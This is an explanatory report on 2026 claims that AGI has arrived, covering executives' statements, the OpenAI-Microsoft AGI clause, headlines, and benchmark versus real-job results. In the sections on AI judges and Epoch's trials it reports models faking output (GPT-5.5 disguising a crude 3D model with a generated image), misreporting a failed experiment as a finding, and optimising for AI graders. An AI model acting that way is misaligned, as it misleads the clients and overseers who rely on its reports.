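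Eleven days later, on 6 September, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and credited OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data-centre campus in Abilene, Texas. Lochmiller had called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI". According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), Huang's post also mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra and the 400,000 due to come online next. The post did not define AGI. By the next morning it had over 10 million views.

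Nvidia sells those chips and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February, so Huang spoke as both a supplier and an investor. These interests do not make him wrong, but they are a good reason to ask which bar he had in mind, and he gave readers no way to tell. The post was a fairly modest claim about business if he still meant the billion-dollar company, but a far bigger one if he meant that Astra matches people across intellectual work.

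### OpenAI's "AGI era"

Brockman spoke three days before Huang, at the press briefing for Astra's launch on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He thought people looking back in a couple of years might date the creation of AGI to about this model. He said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

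When asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler quotes The New Stack's account of this answer in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Brockman had already called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". These descriptions were candid, but they made the claim very hard to test because they set no threshold for AGI.

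Reports differ on whether Brockman had a definition in mind. The AGI Society found none in his remarks. The Next Web says he used "systems generally smarter than humans", which it wrongly attributes to OpenAI's charter. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gives the same phrase as OpenAI's definition but does not attribute it to Brockman. Even if he did mean this, the phrase does not set a clear threshold. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age, "Which humans? Smarter at what?"

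As evidence, Brockman stressed that Astra can operate a computer much as a person does, moving through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, often at superhuman speed. In Franzen (2026), *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, he explains that companies have had to write a separate connection between an AI model and each program it needs, but an AI that can use the interface those programs already have for people doesn't need one. This is a good argument that Astra is more general than earlier agents, but it is little evidence of whether Astra's work in those programs is as good as a person's.

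He also announced that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated", referring to Astra's near-perfect score with OpenAI's own harness. The ARC Prize said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. OpenAI's official account didn't use the term, and its launch posts listed benchmark results. Information Age notes that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and was already valued at more than $852 billion, so the company had a clear interest in the launch going well.

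Shortly before the launch, Altman told the Sources podcast that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that many people would look at current models and conclude that it had arrived. But he also called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". He thought declaring it would have no significance, and said that people at OpenAI talk much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence". He and Brockman therefore disagreed more about whether the label was worth using than about what the models could do.

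Altman had already called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, according to The Decoder. A few months later, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that they wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would define what that meant at that point. The Decoder criticises this as a way for Altman to choose whatever goal suits him. An autonomous researcher is still a more specific milestone than AGI, but OpenAI could lower the bar for it just as easily if it waits until the deadline to define it.

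### What the critics said

Gary Marcus answered Huang's post within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. The complaint about the missing definition would be fair no matter how capable Astra turned out to be.

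Marcus's own bar is less settled than this suggests. Besides coauthoring the "well-educated adult" definition with Hendrycks, he worked with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, on a list of ten things that AGI should be able to do. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the well-educated adult standard concrete and mentions three items: laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours, and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Most adults can do the first and many can do the second, but hardly anyone can do the third. Forrester, which thinks a barely competent AGI has arrived, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence, and the screenplay item gives that accusation some support.

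Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of the University of New South Wales' AI institute, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This prediction assumes a strict reading of the human-level definition, on which a few silly failures are enough to disqualify a system. Chen and colleagues, who think AGI already exists, would reply that nobody holds people to that standard. Walsh's argument about the evidence was stronger. He pointed out that ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system copes with new problems, which is only part of human intelligence, and he doubted that any single test could measure all of it.

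Rebecca Johnson objected that the hype moved too quickly from scores on particular tests to talk of an era. She did not believe Astra was AGI, because no definition or measure was stable enough to support that judgment. Her premise supports the weaker conclusion that nobody can say whether Astra was AGI.

The economist Basil Halperin, a fourth sceptic, told Fortune that by the standard of a well-educated adult, "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. His experience doesn't bear directly on Astra, the model that Brockman and Huang were praising.

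### What the word was worth to OpenAI and Microsoft

When OpenAI announced Microsoft's first investment in July 2019, it said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement from that announcement onward through OpenAI's web pages. Elon Musk, in a lawsuit against OpenAI reproduced by HackerNoon, quotes the company's website as saying that AGI "is excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft".

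A declaration of AGI could have ended Microsoft's access to what would be OpenAI's most valuable technology. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. OpenAI also stood to gain from declaring it, and its only standard was the charter's loose phrase about "most economically valuable work".

In December 2024 The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a more concrete definition of AGI in an unpublished 2023 document. As Willison quotes the report, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Slashdot's headline, *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone*, is typical of how people remember the agreement, which sounds like an extreme case of defining AGI by money instead of intelligence.

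The $100 billion profit condition in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft probably raised the bar for AGI. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says the agreement added the condition to the charter-style definition, so OpenAI's systems would have had to meet both. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. Profit is a poor definition of intelligence, but a condition that was hard to meet made sense as a safeguard for Microsoft, which would lose its rights on the day OpenAI met it.

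The AGI threshold may not have been fixed. California Insider describes a January 2023 Microsoft memo that came out in a trial over OpenAI. It gave Microsoft a target return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment. The target would rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI paid it. Four such increases would have taken $92 billion to about $191 billion before inflation. If the AGI threshold followed the investors' maximum return, it would have risen each year even if the technology had not changed.

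The wording was also open to dispute, because OpenAI could have used forecasts, rather than profits already made, to show "the ability to generate" profits. This may explain why the companies still fell out in 2025. According to OODA Loop's summary of a report, OpenAI executives, including Altman, believed they were close to being able to declare AGI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark, and Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause.

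The two sides compromised on 28 October 2025. In the announcement published by OpenAI (2025), an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, so it could no longer lose everything at once. Several things still depended on the panel's verdict or on the arrival of AGI:

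- Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its cloud service's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers, lasted only until AGI.
- Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

According to Slashdot's summary, Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue is 20%. A panel of experts could end this arrangement by agreeing that AGI had been achieved. The announcement did not define AGI or specify who would choose the panel. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement saying that the contractual definition was unchanged, again without giving it.

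OpenAI announced an investment of up to $50 billion from Amazon on the same day. Two days earlier, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information that $35 billion of this might depend on OpenAI going public or reaching an AGI milestone. According to GeekWire, the public filing describes a milestone that would oblige Amazon to pay within five business days, but the definition is blacked out. Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire takes this as a sign that the hidden milestone is something else. But Altman was talking about deals that AGI would end, so his statement doesn't rule out a payment that AGI would trigger.

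The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft ended on 27 April 2026. Under the new terms (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft's licence through 2032 is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both read the phrase about technology progress as ending the clause.

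OpenAI thus gave up the trigger without ever using it, and about four months later its president welcomed reporters to the AGI era. The timing fits a sincere change of mind about as well as it fits a sales pitch. On the cynical reading, OpenAI could now make the claim without risk, since there was no longer a panel to reject it or a partner to take offence. Siegler says much the same, and sees no downside for OpenAI in using a "marketing term" for marketing. But OpenAI had also lost its largest contractual reason to make the claim, and Astra did not exist while the clause was in force.

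### How the headlines carried the claims

Siegler complained that Brockman's closing line would be in every headline, whatever else Brockman had said, and he was roughly right. Axios attributed "Welcome to the AGI era" to OpenAI, but in the article Brockman states a personal belief and leaves the verdict to users. In Constantin's headline, Brockman says AGI "has arrived", but in the text he says "I think we're there" and invites readers to decide for themselves. Franzen's VentureBeat headline opens with the welcome, while the caveat about Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score comes far down the article.

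Huang did not hedge in his post. Revell's (2026) *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, for Fox Business, and Kanchwala's *'AGI Has Arrived'*, for the Free Press Journal, quoted him in their headlines without comment, although Kanchwala's summary mentions that researchers disputed his claim. Other outlets were openly sceptical. TechSpot said in its headline that he was selling GPUs again, and TechRadar said much the same in *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'*.

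All these headlines attributed the claim to someone or put it in quotation marks instead of reporting AGI as a plain fact, but none gave the speaker's definition of AGI. In the articles, journalists often supplied their own. For Brockman's claim alone, they used three different bars. Franzen used the charter's "most economically valuable work", Constantin used "generally smarter than humans", and Information Age said AGI usually means a system as intelligent as humans.

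The Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says 'AGI has arrived'* called AGI a vague term, then explained it as the point when AI can do intellectual tasks at least as well as a human. Readers would reasonably conclude that Huang thinks Astra can do this. Perhaps he does, but the last bar he had named was a company worth a billion dollars. The misunderstanding Ng describes can therefore arise even when a speaker proposes no lower definition, if the speaker leaves the term undefined and a reporter adds the usual meaning.

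Journalists can also lower the bar by accident. When reporting on the October 2025 agreement, Fortune said that OpenAI's definition covered most economically valuable "cognitive" tasks and required AI to do them at least as well as a human. The definition in OpenAI's charter is not limited to cognitive tasks, and it requires AI to outperform humans. There are only a handful of these articles, and they show what readers saw but don't establish what readers came to believe.

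### Lowered bars, missing bars and sincere claims

| Statement | Bar offered | Evidence cited | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, 2024 | Passing any test | None, since it was a forecast | Lower bar, if he meant existing tests |
| Huang, 23 March 2026 | Building a billion-dollar company, even briefly | Popularity of AI agents | Lower bar, openly stated |
| Altman, shortly before Astra's launch | None | What many people would think of current models | No bar, and a hedged claim |
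| Brockman, 3 September 2026 | At most "generally smarter than humans" | Computer use and ARC-AGI-3 | No usable bar, possibly a sincere high one |
| Huang, 6 September 2026 | None | Astra itself | No bar |

Only Huang's March statement clearly combines a declaration of AGI with a lower bar. It fits Ng's description well, except that Huang gave his definition in the same conversation, so people who heard the whole exchange could discount the claim, unlike those who saw only "we've achieved AGI".

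Chen and colleagues are the best example of a sincere claim that AI has met a high bar. They published a definition along with their evidence, which gave critics something to dispute. Brockman may be equally sincere. He said which abilities had impressed him and admitted that others might disagree, and OpenAI executives' reported views in 2025 suggest that some of them had thought for a while that AGI was close. Those executives also stood to gain from a declaration at the time, so their belief is weak evidence that the bar had been met.

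Among these three executives, declaring AGI without stating a bar was at least as common as lowering the bar, the practice Ng criticized. A claim with no stated bar is also harder to challenge. Luria could answer the March claim by pointing out that nobody had yet seen an AI build a billion-dollar company, but the September post included no comparable test.

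## How the same models do on benchmarks and on whole jobs

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model that Brockman and Huang praised in September 2026, scored 99.9% on a well-known test of unfamiliar puzzles. It matched the professional's work on about 21% of a set of real freelance projects. When the research group Epoch AI gave it tasks from Epoch's own office, it met about two-thirds of the requirements, which Epoch considered a failure. These figures are on different scales, so the differences between them aren't meaningful, but they show that a model can get a near-perfect score on a benchmark and still fail at a job.

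### ARC-AGI-3 and its human baseline

The puzzle test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes one game that resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games require only very basic knowledge, so training on most of the internet is not an obvious advantage.

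Before the launch, the organisers tried the games on about 500 members of the public, whom they did not select for skill at puzzles. They paid each person $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game completed. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it. If five people finish a level in 20, 25, 30, 50 and 90 actions, the baseline is 30, and an AI that needs 28 beats it. The baseline excludes people who never finished the level, so it is somewhat harder to beat than the performance of an average member of the public.

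The organisers count actions because a program that tries every possible move will eventually find many solutions, but will use far more moves than a person who has understood the rules. They expected AI to still need much more exploration than people even after it could finish the games. But Astra, at its highest reasoning setting and with a harness suited to it, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

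This result is more impressive than a high exam mark, because knowing a lot of facts would not have produced it. But the action count doesn't include how long the model thinks before each move. Astra's 99.9% run also cost nearly $19,000, whereas the organisers paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

The ARC Prize ran Astra in two main harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. Astra wrote very good notes, inventing a sort of private algebra to record where each object was and which moves to make in which order, and it scored 62.7%. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features OpenAI built to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense older material when a session gets long. With the adapter, Astra scored 99.9%.

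The scores at different reasoning settings suggest that memory explains most of the difference. In the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at the low setting and 62.7% at the highest, though it scored 35.2% with no reasoning. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including no reasoning. More reasoning about each move made up for only part of the missing memory.

The ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, and 62.7% falls well short of that. But the adapter is closer to how the human testers played, so its score is better to compare with the human baseline. The standard score is better evidence of a separate skill, deciding what will matter later and writing it down, which a worker needs to hand a long project over to a colleague.

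OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher figure, 99.9%, in its opening summary and describes it as the limit of what the test can measure. It also quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize as saying that Astra had in effect reached human level on this benchmark. His statement was accurate, but a hurried reader could easily miss that it applied only to the benchmark.

The ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone. But when it launched ARC-AGI-3, before any model had succeeded, it warned that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Its reason is that the games are much simpler than the world. The same action always has the same effect, and every game has a definite goal and end. In real work, a client may change their mind halfway through a project, or be unable to say what they want until they see something they don't like.

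### The models of November 2026

OpenAI's next model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. It needed 64.1% fewer actions than the human baseline on the 25 public games, according to the Chinese news report 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026). But in the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure relayed by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released the same month, scored 79% in the standard harness (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). A headline comparing OpenAI's 100% with Anthropic's 79% would therefore be misleading, because Fable 5.2 scored higher when both models used the same harness.

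Some testers disliked working with GPT-6.2 Astra despite its perfect score. Theo Browne, an early tester, called it the worst model release in OpenAI's history, though he praised its code reviews, its work on 3D and games, and its ability to operate a computer. Another tester, Matt Shumer, found it basically unusable. Mowshowitz thinks the model can solve extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wants it to do.

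This weakness is odd in a model that had just inferred the hidden goal of every game in ARC-AGI-3. But a game has one correct goal, and the player finds out when they reach it. People leave most of the goal unstated when they make a request, and a model can finish the wrong task without finding out.

Specialised professional tests show the same unevenness. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis runs GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields such as chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came top overall but was bad at software engineering. The benchmark deliberately leaves out fields such as government and real estate, to measure AI where it is likely to be most valuable. That is sensible for someone deciding which model to buy, but it makes the overall score a poor guide to whether a model meets a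 human-level definition of AGI, which also depends on fields where AI is less valuable.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests work that is much closer to a job. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 completed freelance projects. Each project has a written brief, the files a worker needs, and a professional's finished work (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Another wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover.

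Half the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and some took over 100. The typical price was $200. The AI receives the brief and the files and has to deliver the whole thing. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and give it one of three ratings:

1. It is worse, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It meets the brief as well as the professional's work does, and a reasonable client would accept it.
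3. It is acceptable and better overall than the professional's work.

The automation rate is the share of projects with a rating of 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists. They found that work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, especially in design, so they had the evaluators judge each piece as a whole.

The best system scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) is the source for the November figures, which come from Anthropic's launch of Fable 5.2. The project counts in the table are calculated from the percentages.

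| Date | System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

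Some outlets give 16.1% for Fable 5, including The Decoder in *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. This is probably because US export controls cut the evaluation short after 218 projects, as 凤凰网's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports. Thirty-five successes out of 218 is 16.1%. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The 15.8% figure matches 38 successes out of 240, which suggests that the Center later finished the set and Fable 5 succeeded on three more projects. The difference is trivial, and both figures can be correct because they cover different numbers of projects.

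The jump from 4.2% to 15.8% partly reflects better tools. For the July results, the Center gave each model a computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI that criticised the work until it rated the work acceptable or the money ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose output costs more. Using a better set-up is a legitimate way to measure what AI can do, since a business would also want the best one available.

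Even so, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months is remarkable, and it casts doubt on forecasts that most freelance work would stay out of reach for long. Mowshowitz calls the gain on this index large and important, although Fable 5.2 barely improved on Opus 5.5 on some other tests. The rise also illustrates the worry about setting the bar too high. Someone who read in October 2025 that AI failed 97.5% of freelance projects could have concluded that freelancers had little to fear. AI still fails most of them, so the verdict is still "not AGI", even though the share of acceptable work has grown more than sixteenfold.

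### What 41.3% means

A score of 41.3% does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote jobs, a point Hinchcliffe also stresses. The index covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelance site Upwork. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve physical work or dealing with people, and projects whose success takes time to show, such as improving a website's ranking in search results. They also excluded back-end software development because evaluators could not easily check it on their platform. Excluding work with people probably makes AI look more capable than it is, though excluding back-end development may have the opposite effect.

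Each project counts equally, whether it cost $50 or $10,000. The average price was $633, more than three times the typical price, so a few expensive projects account for much of the money. A model that completes 41.3% of the projects could therefore earn a much larger or smaller share of the fees. This matters for economic definitions of AGI, which concern the value of the work rather than the number of projects.

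The comparison with a professional is also stricter than it sounds. The freelancers who supplied the projects had an average of 89 earlier jobs on Upwork. They provided samples of their own past work, and most people would choose a sample they were proud of. If another competent freelancer did the same 240 projects, evaluators would probably rate some of the results as worse than the originals. A rate of 100% is therefore above the ordinary human level, and 41.3% does not mean "41.3% of the way to human".

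The Center for AI Safety found that the models' success rate did not fall as the human completion time of a project rose. If anything, it rose slightly. The models of July 2026 still could not transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would have taken a person hours. Freelancers therefore cannot judge how safe their work is from AI by how long it takes.

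A client who sends ten projects to Fable 5.2 can expect about four acceptable results but will not know which four. When the best rate was still 4.2%, Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who helped create the index, told HCAMag (*Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*) that AI agents could do parts of a project but could rarely complete all of it reliably. Logos were an exception, and evaluators sometimes preferred the AI's. Until the client can trust the other kinds of work, somebody has to inspect all ten results, and how much the client saves depends on how long that takes.

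### AI judges overrated the work

An AI that could inspect the work would make the remaining failures much less of a problem. The Center for AI Safety tried to build one, mainly because human evaluation is expensive. Its AI judge opened both pieces of work in real programs and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The Center adjusted the judge's strictness until its pass rate for four older systems matched the human evaluators' rate of about 3.3%, then used it to evaluate two newer models.

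The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, nearly three times the 6.25% that human evaluators passed, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice the evaluators' 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so such a judge is useful for deciding which of two models is better, but not whether either is good enough.

In GPT-5.5's floor-plan project, the client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 produced a crude, misshapen 3D model and faked an attractive picture with an image generator. An evaluator who opened the 3D file would see this immediately, but an AI judge that is bad at using 3D software, for the same reasons the AI worker is, would see only the picture.

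This problem could get worse as models improve. Mowshowitz finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. A company that announces AGI because its AI does most office tasks "as well as an expert" should therefore say whether people or an AI graded the work. The GPT-5.5 results suggest that an AI grader could report a success rate of 18% when the true rate is 6%.

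Human evaluators also make mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but nearly all the work was bad at that point. Two evaluators who rejected everything without looking would have agreed every time and been right about 97% of the time. Agreement on work as good as Fable 5.2's would be a better test of the method, because much of that work must be close to the threshold for acceptance.

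### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own staff's daily work, starting in February 2026 with the tasks of one researcher, Anson Ho. One task in its *How close is AI to taking my job* was to move an article from Google Docs to two websites. The AI transferred only part of the article, to only one of the sites, and handled the footnotes badly. It failed Ho's other tasks too.

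Epoch later expanded this into a larger trial, in which six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in October, meeting an average of 65% of the items on the list that Epoch would use to assess an employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

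Work that is 65% right can be worthless because the missing items are often the ones that matter. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it allowed them too little text to work with, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Even if the write-up had scored points for being clear and well organised, a reader who trusted it would have learned something false. In a design task, Fable 5.1 made the less serious mistake of producing a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's clean style.

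Hong and colleagues say that staff would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if a person had submitted it, but they do not say that the work was useless. Suppose a report takes a researcher eight hours, and checking and repairing the AI's version takes three. The AI has failed by Epoch's standard but still saved five hours. If checking and repairing takes ten hours, using the AI has added two hours of work, even if its report scored 65%. An executive cannot tell from the score alone which of these is the case.

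The trial's design also tends to understate what AI can do. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Removing such tasks keeps the trial useful for finding out what AI still can't do. But if Epoch removes every task that AI masters, the models will keep failing the remaining ones even as they do more of Epoch's work. A measure of how much of that work AI can do would need to include the removed tasks.

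Epoch repeated the trial in November with six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard. These included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, a measure that combines results from many benchmarks. The findings are compatible because being better than every other model is a much lower bar than being good enough to work alone.

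Eleven tasks at one employer are a small sample. Epoch's staff were also judging whether AI could replace them, and their standard may be higher than a typical office's. Still, their conclusion agrees with that of the Remote Labor Index, in which different people judged very different work.

### How close this comes to Ng's test

Like Ng's Turing-AGI Test, Epoch's trial treats the AI as a new employee with real work to do. The most important difference is that Ng's test includes days of training and feedback. A new designer who handed in a cluttered chart on Monday would get feedback and might do much better by Thursday. Epoch gave the models no such chance, and plenty of competent people would also fail a job if they got only one attempt at each task.

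*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) provides some evidence that feedback can improve a model's work. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model's first version was accurate but joyless. After he complained, it produced a childish game that involved ringing bells. It eventually built a website on 35 major works, which he thinks would have taken people months. Each correction took the model minutes, but it did not notice any of the problems by itself.

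That would help Fable 5.2 in Ng's test, where a judge points out mistakes. It also suggests that many of these failures involve models misjudging their own work. GPT-6 Astra didn't notice that its experiment had gone wrong. The Center for AI Safety added an AI critic to the Remote Labor Index because AI workers tended to be too optimistic about their own output. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, a player can tell when it has finished a level. A model that is very good at reaching a goal but bad at judging whether it has reached one would score very well on such a test but do unsatisfactory work for an employer.

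Mollick also gave Fable 5.2 a much smaller version of the task Huang set as a bar in March 2026, which was to build a business worth a billion dollars, even briefly. He told it to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take up no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment salespeople about planned park and water projects. To prepare the first issues, it read the public agendas of 201 local governments. It estimated a 20% to 40% chance of success. Mollick said the plan would have impressed him if it had come from a team of business students. He stopped at a demonstration because he worried that the business would take customers' money without giving them something good in return, so the test didn't show whether the model could run the business.

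### Which definitions the best models meet

The table below compares the models on the tests described so far. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, provider's harness | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Remote Labor Index | Epoch's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 62.7% | 20.8% | 65% of items, a fail |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% | – | Below the employee standard |
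| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 79% | 41.3% | Below the employee standard |

Fable 5.2 does not meet the standard of "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter, even if ties count as wins and the Remote Labor Index represents the whole economy. With 240 projects, the margin of error is about six percentage points in either direction, so the model's true success rate on this kind of work is probably below half. Including physical work would lower the rate further.

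Mollick's own definition is easier to meet. He requires an AI to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer, and he judges Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there. He acknowledges that this excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many, but someone who reads only "almost AGI" would miss that.

Chen and colleagues' case that AGI has already arrived is stronger now than when they published it in early 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics, which goes beyond the doctoral-level problem solving in Chen and colleagues' expert tier. AI's recent proofs of major theorems may also satisfy their superhuman tier. But the failures at Epoch are evidence against their broader claim that AI can do almost every cognitive task a person can.

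The verdicts below apply to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, whichever did better.

| Definition | Verdict | Main evidence | What the evidence cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Fail | 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index | How AI does at physical work or with clients |
| Huang's billion-dollar company | Undecided | Mollick's demonstration of a small business | Whether the AI could run the business and make it grow |
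| Ng's Turing-AGI Test | Undecided, but a fail looks more likely | No model met Epoch's employee standard | How much the models would improve with days of feedback |
| Mollick's definition | Almost, in his judgment | His own trials of Fable 5.2 | Whether a handful of tasks represents most computer work |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains | Undecided | GPT-5's total of 57%, from 2025 | Whether newer models still score zero for storing memories |
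| Chollet and the ARC Prize | Fail, despite matching people on ARC-AGI-3 with the provider's harness | 79% in the standard harness | How quickly AI learns skills that have no fixed rules or goals |
| DeepMind's levels | Meet "emerging", with higher levels undecided | Useful work in many unrelated fields | Which level applies, without an agreed set of tasks |
| Chen and colleagues' tiers | Meet the first two, and arguably the third | Advanced mathematics and physics | Ability in the subjects where AI is weak |
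| Cotra's self-sufficient population | Fail | People still run the mines, power stations and chip factories | How soon AI and robots could take over, since none of these tests covers a supply chain |

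## Surveys and experiments on what people take AGI to mean

Ng assumes that when a company announces AGI, the public takes this to mean that AI can now do any intellectual task a person can. A search found no survey that asked a random sample of people to explain the term in their own words. One may exist, but until someone finds it, this central assumption of Ng's complaint remains untested.

It is reasonable to guess that people who know the term AGI take it to mean human-level AI, because news articles and pollsters usually explain it that way. In an article on British attitudes, for example, YouGov explained it as AI with the full range of mental abilities found in people and animals. Anyone who learned the term from the news has probably seen a similar definition, but it is less clear how many people know the term at all.

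### How well people know the vocabulary

Polls on AI vocabulary mostly cover terms other than "AGI". In April 2026, YouGov found that 34% of Americans could identify what "LLM" stands for (large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT), while 48% weren't sure. Even among people who used AI every day, only 41% got it right. More people may know what "AGI" stands for, since it has been in more headlines, but someone can know that without knowing what "general" adds to "artificial intelligence".

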